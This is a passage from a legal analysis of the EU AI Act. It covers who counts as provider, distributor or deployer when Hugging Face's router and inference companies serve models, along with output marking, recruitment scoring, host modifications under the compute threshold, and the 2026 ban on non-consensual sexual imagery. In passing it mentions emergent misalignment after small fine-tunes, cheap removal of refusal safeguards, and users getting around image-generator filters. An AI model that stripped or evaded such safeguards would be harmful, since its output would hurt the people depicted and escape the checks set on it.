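The last step runs every minute, in batches of up to 10,000 requests, according to Hugging Face's *How to be registered as an inference provider on the Hub?*. The same guide explains that each inference company registers a link between a model's name on Hugging Face and the name the company uses on its own servers, and that the router uses this link to direct requests.

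A company can also register a whole group of models at once. For example, it can link all the LoRAs (small add-on files) for a particular image generator to a single server. When an owner uploads a new LoRA with the right tags, the company's server can offer it without anyone at the company having chosen it. Inference companies decide what they serve, but for LoRAs that decision may be only a rule about tags.

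Hugging Face tests each registered model every six hours. It checks that the server answers in the expected format, and that it starts to produce text within 5 seconds or completes other tasks within 30. It also checks whether large language models can call outside tools and return structured data. After a failed test, it removes the company from the active list and retests every hour. The listed tests do not cover marking or the content of the output. Hugging Face could add a watermark check to these tests, at least where a detector is available, so it has a practical way to require marking even though it does not run the model.

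Hugging Face sometimes runs the model itself, because its own HF Inference is one of the services behind the router. According to Hugging Face's *Pricing and Billing*, this service has concentrated since July 2025 on work that CPUs can handle, such as classifying text, producing embeddings and running small older language models like GPT-2. For these requests, Hugging Face does the same job as IONOS. Much of the output is outside the marking duty because it consists of labels or numbers, but that reason doesn't apply to GPT-2, which generates text.

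### Who bills and who promises what

The developer in Milan pays Hugging Face, or pays the inference company directly if the app uses that company's key. The lack of a markup does not make the service non-commercial, because inference companies need a paid Hugging Face plan to register their models, and developers on paid plans receive credits. When it announced that the French cloud company Scaleway had joined, Hugging Face wrote that it might share revenue with its partners in future.

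Hugging Face's general contract, the *Terms of Service* (2022), is older than the router and refers to the "Inference API", the former name of HF Inference. The terms were still in place on 21 October 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Terms of Service*, a page that tracks changes to the contract. They make users solely responsible for how they use the service, which Hugging Face supplies "as is" and may change or stop without notice. Each side's liability is limited to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, or $50 for a free service, except in cases such as fraud and gross negligence. Users must also cover Hugging Face's costs if their use leads to a claim against the company.

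Hugging Face makes a few promises about data, including that it encrypts requests in transit. Its *Security & Compliance* says inference companies are responsible for their own security and refers developers to each company's data policy. A developer who lets the router choose the company may therefore have to read several policies to find out what could happen to one article.

| Question | IONOS | Router, with a Hugging Face token | Router, with the developer's own key |
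|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model? | IONOS | An inference company, sometimes Hugging Face | The company that issued the key |
| Who selects that company? | The customer, by choosing IONOS | Hugging Face, unless the developer names one | The developer |
| Who bills? | IONOS | Hugging Face | The inference company |
| What uptime does the seller promise? | 99.9% | None in Hugging Face's general terms | None from Hugging Face; the inference company may promise some |
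| Who marks the output? | IONOS | Hugging Face's documentation does not assign the task | Hugging Face's documentation does not assign the task |

The contract determines whether Hugging Face or its customer bears a loss, but it cannot remove a duty that the AI Act imposes. If Hugging Face were the provider of a system that produced pictures not marked as AI-generated, the clause making users solely responsible would be no defence against a fine.

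### Is an interface for software enough to make a system?

Recital 97 lists an API as one way of placing a *model* on the market, which supports an inference company's claim that it does not provide a system. Article 3(66) supports the opposite view, because it defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on a general-purpose model and can serve many purposes, whether people use it directly or build it into other AI systems. Something can therefore be a system even if customers mainly build it into their own products, and the definition does not require a screen or a text box. In paragraph 30 of the guidelines, the European Commission also mentions machine-to-machine calls between AI systems, so it accepts that one system's user may be another program.

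The Commission's first example of a provider covers companies whose business customers integrate the product into their existing processes "without the need for modifications or additional components", which suggests a possible test. An API that takes a prompt and returns a finished picture seems to pass, because the customer needs only a few lines of code to call it. An embedding model is more doubtful, because the lists of numbers it returns are of little use until the customer adds a database and a search function. But the Commission does not mention APIs in this example or explain whether the code that calls one is an additional component.

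Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) normally treat the app's developer as the system provider, but thought a company that supplied ready-made user interface code with its API might be one too. In their conclusions, they went further and suggested that the Commission use its guidelines to classify every company offering a ready-to-use model API as the provider of an AI system. They argued that an API is one way of adding an interface to a model. Their main concern was that, without this change, the marking duty falls on many small app developers. Only a few companies develop advanced image models, and those companies can build in stronger marks and are easier to supervise.

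The proposal faces several objections. The Commission did not adopt it when it explained who counts as a provider in the July 2026 guidelines, and guidelines cannot change the Act. The proposal would also leave little of the distinction in Recital 97, because almost every model that runs on a server for customers would become a system, and only downloadable files would still be just models. It also suits companies that sell access to models they trained themselves better than it suits inference companies, which cannot add a watermark during training. IONOS largely overcomes this last objection by marking the text and pictures from other developers' models as they are generated.

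The objection from Recital 97 is weaker if one API can supply both a model and a system. Sun and colleagues argue that stored instructions, the setting that controls how random the output is, and simple rule-based filters are not part of the model. A company that runs a model for customers usually adds some of these. Sun and colleagues also argue that a seller who bundles a model with other components keeps the duties of a model provider. If so, the recital can treat an API as a way to market a model without ruling out that the same API also delivers a system. They don't draw this conclusion, and when they discuss apps built on APIs, they treat the app as the system and what lies behind the API as the model.

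For companies that sell finished text or pictures, IONOS's reading is the better one. Their servers infer an output from an input, as Article 3(1) requires of a system, and their customers receive a working service rather than a component that still needs a server. But a court could give more weight to the recital, and an inference company that relied on it today would have a reasonable argument.

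### What each answer means for marking

If an API supplies only a model, the inference company has no marking duty under Article 50(2). The developer in Milan, who offers the app to the public, has the whole duty. As with the demo widget, marking would be easier for pictures than for finished text such as the summaries.

The Act requires marking only as far as technically feasible. In paragraph 81, the Commission writes that feasibility does not depend on an individual provider's resources, so the developer could not argue that its budget is too small. But the Commission also relates feasibility to the technical architecture, so the developer could argue that an API returning plain text leaves no way to add a watermark. An authority could reply that IONOS sells the same kind of access with a watermark included, and that the developer should have chosen such a supplier.

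If an API supplies a system, the inference company must mark the output, and the developer remains the provider of the app. The summaries need only one watermark, because the developer may rely on the supplier's marking but remains responsible for it. Paragraph 78 applies the same principle to detection, so a developer who used IONOS would have to ensure that IONOS's procedure for checking text was adequate.

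An inference company could not avoid the duty merely because its output goes to a program first. The Commission exempts machine-to-machine output only if no person is exposed to it, and people read the summaries in the Milan app. The company usually cannot tell from a request whether anyone will read the answer. Marking almost everything, as IONOS does, avoids that problem but also affects customers who need no marks.

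The answer also affects who supervises the company. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that the AI Office, rather than a national authority, is the supervisor when the same entity provides both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. By its own description of its role, IONOS therefore answers to a national authority. A developer that sells its own model through an API would answer to the AI Office. If an API supplied only a model, an inference company running someone else's unchanged weights would answer to neither for unmarked output.

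### The router's own role

If the inference company supplies a system, Hugging Face makes that system available to customers in the Union as part of its business. This fits the definition of a distributor much better than storing model weights does. A distributor does not have to mark outputs, but a national authority could order Hugging Face under Article 79 to stop routing requests to an image generator that leaves its outputs unmarked. Hugging Face could comply easily, since it already drops companies that fail its tests. If the inference company supplies only a model, Hugging Face cannot be its distributor.

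Hugging Face is probably not an importer, even though some of the inference companies are American. An importer must be in the Union, and the contract for the service is with Hugging Face, Inc., a Delaware corporation. This reasoning would not apply to a European subsidiary that supplied the service.

An authority might also argue that Hugging Face is the provider. When the router chooses automatically, the developer uses Hugging Face's address and token, pays Hugging Face and may not notice which company handled the request. The authority could fairly argue from this that the service carries Hugging Face's name. It is much less clear that Hugging Face developed the system, because the inference companies build and run the servers. The authority would have to treat the router and all the servers behind it as one system that Hugging Face had assembled. This would be difficult if the developer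 had chosen a particular company, and more difficult if the developer had also used that company's key.

Hugging Face is not the deployer of the summarising app, even if it chooses which server handles each request, because the developer decides what the model is used for.

### A recruitment firm that ranks applicants

Suppose that in early 2028 a recruitment firm in Rotterdam receives 400 applications for a warehouse manager job. An employee writes a short program that sends each CV and the job description through Hugging Face's router to an open general-purpose model. The model returns a score from 0 to 100 and two sentences explaining it. The program sorts the applicants by score, and the recruiters read the top 30 applications.

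Selecting job applicants is one of the high-risk uses in Annex III, and the rules for those uses will have applied since December 2027. The Act exempts some systems that perform only minor tasks, but not systems that profile people, which scoring a CV almost certainly does. The parties' roles are as follows:

| Party | Contribution to the ranking tool | Role under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | The weights | Provider of the general-purpose model |
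| Hugging Face | The routing service | Distributor of the inference company's system, if that company supplies one |
| Inference company | The running model | Provider of a general-purpose system, if an API is enough to make one |
| Recruitment firm | The instructions, the program and the decision to use it for hiring | Provider and deployer of the high-risk ranking system |

The firm is the provider whether a court treats the inference company's API as supplying a model or a system. If the inference company supplies only a model, the firm has turned it into a system and put that system into service for its own use. The European Commission's guidelines give a similar example of an organisation that develops a chatbot in-house and uses it under its own name. If the inference company already supplies a system, Article 25(1)(c) makes the firm the provider of a high-risk system, because the rule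 covers a company that changes the purpose of an existing system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The firm must therefore assess the tool's risks, prepare technical documentation, keep logs, provide for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment before using it. Article 26(11) also requires the firm, as deployer, to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. These duties apply in full even though the firm does not control the weights or the server, because it alone decided to use the model for hiring.

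The owner and the inference company avoid the high-risk duties because neither offered its product for screening job applicants. If the inference company had advertised its API for that use, it would have become part of the intended purpose, and the company could itself be the provider of a high-risk system.

Marking matters less here than for the news app. The Commission excludes short sequences of numbers, so the scores need no mark. The reasons are generated text, and the exemption for internal business applications probably does not cover them, because it is limited to strictly technical output and they give an opinion about a job applicant. But they are only two sentences long, which is too short to need a watermark under the code of practice.

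### Written agreements with suppliers

The firm cannot document the tool without help. It needs to know how the owner tested the model, where the model performs badly, which version of the weights the inference company runs and when that company plans to change it. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement, meant to secure this help by specifying the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that a supplier must give. The duty covers suppliers of services as well as those of tools and components.

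The inference company is covered whether its API supplies a model or a system, because running the model is a service in either case. The open-source exception does not apply to the company, because it is limited to third parties that make tools, services, processes or components accessible to the public under a free and open-source licence. The company sells access to its servers on commercial terms, even if the model has such a licence.

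The owner of the model cannot use the exception either, because the model is general-purpose. It is less clear what Article 25(4) requires of an owner who has never heard of the firm. The owner arguably supplies nothing to the firm, which obtained the running model from the inference company. But the exception covers people who merely make components accessible to the public, and they would not need an exception unless the rule otherwise applied to them. On that reading, the owner of a popular open model would need an agreement with every company that built a high-risk system on it. Standard terms published with the model might be the only workable way to make those agreements.

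Hugging Face's position is also harder to defend for routing than for storage. A repository through which others supply their models is probably outside Article 25(4), but the router provides the firm with a continuing service by selecting the server and carrying the applicants' data. If the article covers that service, the 2022 terms fall well short of the required agreement, because they promise no assistance and allow Hugging Face to change the service without notice.

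With automatic routing, two applicants for the same job may be scored on different companies' servers, because the router can switch when another company becomes the fastest or the current one breaks down. The firm may have an agreement with only one of these companies, so it should name one inference company in its requests. It could also use a key from that company, which gives it a direct contract. OVHcloud's *AI Endpoints*, documentation from a French cloud company that works with Hugging Face, describes this option. A firm with a Team or Enterprise plan can also disable the inference companies it does not want.

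With IONOS, the firm would get the API and the server from one supplier and negotiate one agreement for both. It would still be the provider of the ranking tool, because IONOS accepts that role only for its own hub. In either arrangement, the firm would have to keep its own record of requests and answers, since Hugging Face does not store them and IONOS leaves logging to the customer.

As adopted in 2024, Article 25 also required the original provider of a system to give information and reasonable technical access to anyone who made the system high-risk by changing its purpose, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out such a change. Because the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, firms and their suppliers have until December 2027 to put agreements in place.

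## Hosts that alter a model or offer one withheld from the EU

A host (a platform or inference company that runs other people's models) can change those models, for instance to save memory or suit a customer. Under the European Commission's test, most such changes are too small to make the host the provider of a general-purpose model. The same changes can more easily make the host the provider of an AI system, because the Commission sets no minimum size for changes to systems. A host may also become the provider of a model it has not changed if the developer has excluded the EU market and the host offers the model there.

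### What hosts do to models

Hosts change models, or the way they behave, in five main ways:

- Quantisation stores each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. The model then needs less memory and often runs faster, though its answers may get slightly worse.
- Fine-tuning continues the training on extra examples, such as a customer's past support conversations. A LoRA does this with a small add-on file and leaves the original weights as they were.
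- Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them.
- A system prompt is a set of stored instructions that the host places before every user's prompt, such as an instruction to answer only questions about tax.
- A filter is separate software that checks prompts or outputs and blocks some of them.

Quantisation, fine-tuning and merging change the model, while system prompts and filters leave the weights alone.

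Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, goes further than any of these. Hacker and Holweg's law-journal article *The regulation of fine-tuning* treats the small model as new. A host that distils a model would therefore be the developer of the result, without having to meet a special test for modifications.

### When a modified model gets a new provider

Recital 109 of the Act limits the duties of someone who modifies a general-purpose model to the modification itself, but the Act does not explain which modifications create duties. Under section 3.2 of the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more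 than a third as many computing operations as training the original did.

The threshold is relative because the same fine-tuning job takes more operations on a larger model. Under a fixed threshold, someone who fine-tuned a large model could become a provider when using the same data on a small model would not have made them one.

The test applies only to those other than the model's own provider. If the provider quantises, merges or further trains the model, the Commission regards the result as the same model at a later stage. Meyers and colleagues point out that a host making an identical compressed copy has to apply the test. Such a host will hardly ever meet the one-third threshold, however.

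### The arithmetic

The Toronto start-up's larger model has 8 billion parameters and took 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train. The mark is a third of that:

7.2 × 10²³ ÷ 3 = 2.4 × 10²³

Suppose a host fine-tunes the model for a customer on 100 million tokens of text. The Commission's formula gives:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁸) = 4.8 × 10¹⁸

This is 1/50,000 of the threshold. At the speed the Commission assumes for an A100 chip, the job would take one chip about nine hours, while reaching the threshold would take about 444,000 chip-hours.

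| Change to the 8-billion model | Training operations | Share of the mark |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, filter or simple quantisation | None | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 0.002% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 0.2% |
| Further training on 5 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10²³ | 100% |

The number of parameters doesn't change, so the host can compare amounts of text. The original training used 15 trillion tokens, and a third of that is 5 trillion.

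A host that neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute uses a substitute threshold. This is a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. For the start-up's model, the substitute is about a seventh of the actual threshold, but the 100-million-token job is still far below the substitute.

The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the one-third compute threshold, but it expects the number to grow. Large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, could meet the threshold. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that training after the initial stage may have accounted for 40% of the total compute used to train OpenAI's o1. A host that did proportionally as much further training on someone else's model would need two-thirds as much compute as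 the original training, which is twice the threshold.

The compute used in a merge is harder to measure, because averaging two sets of weights takes very little computation but each set may have taken a great deal to train. In estimating the compute behind the most advanced models, the European Commission counts the training of every model that went into a merge, but it does not say whether to do the same for the one-third mark. If a host merged the start-up's model with another that had taken as much compute to train, the modification would come to three times the mark if the other model's training counted, and almost nothing if only the merging did.

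The guidelines also leave a gap just below the threshold for general-purpose models. The start-up's smaller model took 8.4 × 10²² operations to train. Training it on another 400 billion tokens would add about 1.7 × 10²², bringing the total just over the 10²³ threshold, so the result would probably be general-purpose. The extra training is less than a third of the original, but the modification test does not clearly apply, because the original was not general-purpose. An authority could instead argue that the host had developed a general-purpose model under the ordinary definition.

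### Who counts as the modifier

When a host fine-tunes a model for a customer, the customer usually chooses the data and the training runs on the host's machines. The Commission gives no example of this arrangement, but it states in its guidelines that a company that has a model developed on its behalf and places it on the market is the provider. A bank that ordered a heavily modified model from a host and published it under its own name would fit that description.

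The other is a footnote on whether the original provider or a downstream company has modified a model. The Commission writes that control over the weights may be an important factor, for example when fine-tuning takes place through an API. If the same factor applies between a host and its customer, a host that keeps the new weights and sells access to everyone seems to be the modifier. This is less clear if the host keeps the weights but only the customer can use them.

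### What the new provider owes

A host that passes the test becomes the provider of the modified model, but its duties cover only its own contribution. According to the European Commission, the host's technical documentation has to describe the modification, and its copyright policy and training-data summary need to cover only the data it added. If the host is outside the Union, it also needs a representative there. The start-up remains responsible for the original model.

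A host that keeps the modified weights on its servers and sells access cannot use the open-source exemption, even if the original was open.

If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too. The host must then notify the Commission and meet the heavier duties for models with systemic risk.

It is uncertain when these duties begin for older models. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (*Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, 2025), in a guest post by compliance professionals, ask what happens if a company modifies an older model before the original provider's compliance deadline of August 2027. The modifier might have to document its changes before it can get any documentation of the original. This could soon matter in practice, since the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026,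 according to Mätzler (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

Provider status may also affect who pays compensation. The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must transpose by December 2026, makes a company liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it. Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act by modifying a model should also count as a new manufacturer. The directive covers only certain kinds of harm, such as injury and damage to consumers' property, so it would not compensate someone for a false criminal accusation in a fine-tuned model's output.

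### Changing a system and offering it under one's own name

The rule for systems has no one-third threshold. In an example in paragraph 11 of the European Commission's guidelines on Article 50, anyone who modifies another provider's generative system and puts it into service under their own name becomes the provider of the modified system. The original provider remains responsible for the original system.

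Suppose a host licenses a finished image generator, trains it for a few hours on photographs of furniture and offers it to shops under its own brand. The training is far too small to make the host the provider of a general-purpose model, but the host is the provider of the new system, so it must mark the system's pictures as AI-generated.

The Commission does not say whether adding a system prompt or filter would be enough to create a new system. It mentions new training data only as an example, and a long system prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour more than a small fine-tune. A filter that blocks a few words would be a weak reason to call the result a new system. For many hosts the question makes no difference, because they start with a bare model and build the system themselves. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, likewise treats a company that does modest fine-tuning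 and sells the product under its own brand as the provider of the system only.

Endal and colleagues describe two companies that had to classify themselves before the guidelines on Article 50 existed. One sells a chatbot platform under a new product name. The platform runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 and adds prompts and retrieval, which lets the model consult a customer's documents. The company concluded that it provided a system but not a model. The other, the Swiss company Unique AI, hosts a platform for banks and insurers and adds chained prompts, retrieval and a tool that turns questions into database searches. On legal advice, it regards itself as a distributor in its usual arrangement with clients, mainly because it does not alter the language model.

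The first company's answer fits the Commission's later guidelines better. Unique AI left the model unchanged, which is a good reason not to treat it as the *model's* provider, but this does not establish who provides the platform Unique AI built around the model.

### High-risk systems under Article 25(1)

Article 25(1) has its own rules for high-risk systems, which will matter from December 2027. A company takes over the provider's role if it does any of the following:

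- puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service;
- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk, as the recruitment firm in Rotterdam did.

Either rebranding a program or substantially modifying it is enough to make a company take on the provider's duties. For example, a host that sold another company's examination-marking program as its own would take on these duties even if it didn't change the code. The same would apply if it substantially modified the program but kept the original name.

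A modification is substantial if the original provider did not foresee it in the conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the intended purpose. Fine-tuning the program on essays in a new language could be substantial if the provider had assessed the program only for English. The Commission has to issue guidelines on substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*). The AI Office was still working on them when CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* appeared in June 2026.

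Hacker and Holweg would extend the branding rule to general-purpose models by analogy. In their view, a company that offered a version of GPT-4 under its own company name would become the model's provider, but a company that used an invented name such as "UnicornGPT" would not. This would affect many hosts, but the argument is weak because lawmakers limited the branding rule to high-risk systems, and the definition of provider requires development as well as a name. The exception for invented names is also odd, since an invented product name can be a trademark.

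### Is compute the right measure?

Hacker and Holweg point to research on "emergent misalignment", in which minimal fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly. Altering the weights that make a model refuse dangerous requests also takes little compute. Endal and colleagues say that, without the developer's help, a modifier may find it hard to estimate the total compute used to train the original model.

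Meyers and colleagues criticise compute thresholds more generally. They expect companies and authorities to focus on measuring operations instead of risks, and some companies to manipulate the count. They mention the number of users as an alternative that is easier to measure and harder to manipulate. That number would indicate how many people a modified model could affect, but not whether the modification had made it more dangerous.

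The Commission's test is more flexible than these criticisms suggest, because the one-third mark is only an indication. A host that spent an afternoon removing the safeguards from a highly capable model could still become its provider if this significantly changed the systemic risk. That is harder to argue for an ordinary model such as the start-up's, because removing refusals may make harmful answers more common without changing the model's generality or adding any capability.

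Hacker and Holweg propose a hybrid test, which they call "compute and consequence scanning". It has two parts:

1. If the modification used more than a third of the original compute, the modifier is presumptively a provider.
2. If it used less, or no training at all, the modifier looks for ways the change could cause harm. It becomes a provider if this reveals a major new or increased risk.

The second part borrows from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how serious, how likely and how hard to detect they are. In the paper's examples, fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would usually pass, but not on hate speech. A system prompt would normally pass unless it told the model to do something like produce hate speech. Retrieval might raise concern if it drew on the files of a nuclear oversight agency, but not on an ordinary company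 archive.

Hacker and Holweg wrote their proposal in response to the Commission's consultation document. The final guidelines are closer to the proposal than that document was, and now also look beyond compute. The main remaining difference is that Hacker and Holweg count discrimination and false statements about individuals as relevant risks, while the Commission mentions only systemic risk. If a host fine-tuned the start-up's model on news reports and the model began to invent criminal accusations against real people, the host would be a provider under their hybrid test but probably not under the Commission's test.

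The hybrid test identifies dangerous changes better than the Commission's threshold, but making the host a provider is often a poor remedy for them. In this example, the host would have to document its changes, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the news reports, but none of this would stop the false accusations. Hacker and Holweg recognise a similar problem when a model retrieves outdated documents, and they prefer to rely on ordinary liability law there unless the consequences could be catastrophic. The hybrid test would also be a lot of work for a host whose customers upload thousands of training sets, because it would have to examine each one, whereas it could check the Commission's cruder threshold quickly.

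### Models withheld from the EU

A host may face more legal risk from offering a model unchanged than from altering one. Suppose a laboratory in California releases a general-purpose model under a licence that bars its distribution and use in the EU, including in products for sale there. An inference company in Texas runs the model anyway and sells access to a customer in Lyon, who uses it to build a public chatbot.

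A model's developer is normally its provider, even if it supplied the model only outside the Union and another company built it into a product for Europe. In section 3.1.3 of its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission makes an exception if the developer has excluded distribution and use on the Union market "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in systems meant for that market. The company that integrates the model into a system and brings that system to the Union then becomes the provider of the model as well as the system.

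How this applies to the company in Texas depends on whether an API supplies a system or only a model. If it supplies a system, the company has integrated the model and become the provider of both the model and the system. If it supplies only a model, the wording suggests that the provider of both is the customer in Lyon, whose chatbot is the first system. The Commission might still prefer to pursue the company in Texas, because the Commission lists access through an API as a way of placing a model on the market.

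The exception has a weak legal basis, because the Act's definition of provider requires a company to have developed the model or had it developed, and neither company did. The Commission says the exception is needed to ensure that every general-purpose model used in the Union complies with the Act. A court could agree with that aim and still find that the definition does not cover these companies.

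If the exception applies, the host's duties cover the whole model, because only a company that has modified a model can have its duties limited to the modification, and this host has modified nothing. It would have to document training it did not carry out and summarise data it may never have seen. The open-source exemption would not apply either, because a licence that excludes the Union does not let everyone use the model. The host could probably not comply without the laboratory's cooperation.

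The Commission does not say what makes an exclusion clear enough. A licence that explicitly bans all distribution and use in the Union would probably qualify, especially if the developer also blocked downloads there. A remark on the model's page that it is "not intended for European users" might not. A licence that refused rights to European companies but let people in Europe use products built by others would not exclude use on the Union market, so the developer would probably remain the provider.

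A platform that only stores the withheld model does not integrate it into anything, so this exception does not make the platform its provider. But if Hugging Face ran the model on HF Inference and offered it to visitors in the Union through its own demo widget, it could become the provider of both the model and the demo. A host can avoid this by refusing to serve the model in the Union or by getting the developer's permission to offer it there. If the developer gave permission, it would no longer be excluding the Union market and would probably be the model's provider again.

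## The ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. It also prohibits systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to providers and deployers. The most relevant passage for hosting platforms is in the law's preamble, which links a provider's duties to how much control the provider keeps over the running system.

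The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added the ban to Article 5, which lists the practices that the Act forbids outright. Point (ba) of Article 5(1) covers sexual material made without consent, and point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material. Paragraphs 1a and 1b narrow the conduct and material that the ban covers. The Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

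### How the ban came about

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, mainly to postpone and simplify parts of the Act. In January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised pictures, which caused an international outcry. The recitals refer more generally to the spread of "nudification" apps, which make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked, and do not mention Grok.

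Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council adopted it on 29 June. Both votes covered the whole package, including the delays to the high-risk rules, so they do not measure support for the ban alone. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the law through Parliament, said in the debate that Parliament had "fought for the ban", according to the European Parliament press release *AI Act*. Companies had until 2 December to make their systems comply.

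### What material the ban covers

Point (ba) covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or shows the person engaged in sexually explicit activity. The person's consent must be explicit, informed, freely given and specific to that use of AI. For example, agreeing to a swimwear shoot does not count as consent to an AI-generated nude version of the photographs.

Under Recital 12, the person's face, voice or body must be realistic, but the setting need not be, so a lifelike nude of a politician on the moon would count and a cartoon would not. The recital also excludes from point (ba) pictures of invented people and pictures of partly undressed people that show no intimate parts or sexual activity. Many of the Grok pictures put women in bikinis, so the ban would not cover much of the material that caused the outcry.

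Editing a picture that is already sexual falls under the ban only if the edit exposes more of the body or changes the sexual activity. For example, the ban covers removing the subject's remaining clothes but not brightening the picture.

Point (bb) uses the definitions in the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse and has no exception for consent. It does allow for national laws that permit someone to handle such material. Recital 13 gives the examples of police investigating a crime and testers checking whether a system complies with the ban.

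### When a provider breaks the ban

A provider breaks the ban by placing a system on the market, or putting it into service, if making the prohibited material is the system's intended purpose. A system with an innocent purpose can also break it, but only if all of these conditions are met:

1. The system's design, training, abilities or user features make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
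2. Users can obtain the material without significant technical modification.
3. The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent the material and correct misuse that the provider has observed or others have reported.

The word "reproducible" should protect a provider whose system produces a forbidden picture once and nobody can repeat the result. The provider must still plan for foreseeable misuse. In the amended Act that Osborne Clarke published, foreseeable misuse means use that goes against the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour. Terms of use that forbid nude pictures are therefore unlikely to be enough by themselves, since some people will predictably ignore them.

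The law is less clear about how well the safeguards must work. Article 5 requires them to "reliably prevent" the material, but under Recital 12 it is enough if they follow the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. The softer reading is still more practical, because no known filter stops every attempt, and requiring perfection would in effect ban most image generators. Under the recital, the ban also should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to make or edit images.

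### The narrower rule for deployers

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. It makes no difference whether the system was built for that purpose, lacked safeguards or had safeguards that the deployer got around. A gossip website that gets around an image generator's strong safeguards to make a nude image of a singer without consent breaks the ban, even though the generator's provider may not have broken it.

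By contrast, an advertising agency doesn't break the ban by using a poorly protected image editor to change the background of a photograph, even if the editor produces a nude by accident. In either case, only the provider could be in breach.

The AI Act's definition of deployer excludes personal non-professional activity. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) is therefore too broad in reporting that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for the forbidden purpose. A teenager who undresses a classmate's photograph at home, for example, is probably not a deployer. The app's provider is still responsible under the Act, and the teenager may be committing a crime under national law, because the ban does not prevent criminal prosecution (Recital 15).

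### How control affects the safeguards

Recital 12 lists examples of safeguards but does not define them. The table gives the ordinary technical meaning of each and shows which ones a host could apply without changing the model's weights.

| Safeguard | What it involves | Host that runs the model or relays requests | Host that only stores the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Removing unsuitable material before training | No | No |
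| Refusal training | Training the model to turn down certain requests | No | No |
| Safe prompt design and output controls | Giving the model standing instructions and limiting what it returns | Yes | No |
| Runtime prompt guardrails | Checking each request before the model processes it | Yes | No |
| Content classification and filtering | Checking each finished picture and blocking it if necessary | Yes | Only for sample pictures and text on the model's page |
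| Usage restrictions | Setting terms of use and limiting who has access | Yes | Yes, for downloads |
| Abuse detection | Looking for signs of misuse | Yes | Only for patterns of uploads and downloads |
| Notice and action | Receiving reports and acting on them | Yes | Yes |

Data cleaning and refusal training are the only safeguards that have to happen during training. A company that runs someone else's model can apply the others, and a router can apply most of those as requests and images pass through it. Hugging Face does not store the content of the requests it routes, so it would have to detect abuse in transit or from patterns in how accounts use the service.

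The recital's most direct reference to control concerns providers that keep "effective control" of a system, for instance through a platform or a web interface. Their safeguards "could include" following cases of misuse and providing ways to report them, so these measures are examples rather than fixed duties. They are also subject to privacy law, so a provider could not justify keeping every customer's photographs indefinitely in case one later proves to be evidence of abuse.

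Control also affects what a provider must do after someone gets around the safeguards. The provider must take corrective measures, but only those that are reasonable for the system and the way it was released. The recital gives open-source releases as an example. The operator of a website can improve a filter for every user the same day. A developer who has published a complete image program as open source can release a corrected version and withdraw the old one, but cannot change the copies on other people's computers.

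Open-source systems are not exempt from the duty to prevent misuse, because the Act's general exemption for them does not cover systems that fall under Article 5. Their developers may find misuse harder to prevent. If anyone can disable a program's filter by deleting a line of code, an authority could reasonably argue that the deletion is not a "significant technical modification" and that the filter was never adequate. Developers who give up control on release therefore have a strong reason to clean the training data and train the model to refuse, since these safeguards are harder to remove.

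Recital 12 links a provider's duties to its control, but control alone does not make a company a provider. For example, a cloud company that rents a server to an image app can switch the server off, but this does not make it responsible for the app's filters. A company that does count as the provider cannot excuse missing filters by saying that somebody else trained the model.

### A purpose-built undressing app

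Suppose a small company runs a web app that turns uploaded photographs of clothed people into nude images, and advertises it as a way to "undress anyone". The advertising establishes the intended purpose, so the company breaks the ban however good its safeguards are. The company is the provider because it built the app and offers it under its own name, even if it uses an open model and rented servers.

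The company might instead present the site as a service for adults who want nude pictures of themselves. This could be lawful, because the ban covers only material made without consent. But under Recital 12, the company would need a reliable way to collect the depicted person's consent and prove it later. An "I have permission" checkbox would hardly be enough, since the uploader may be lying and the person in the photograph never sees it.

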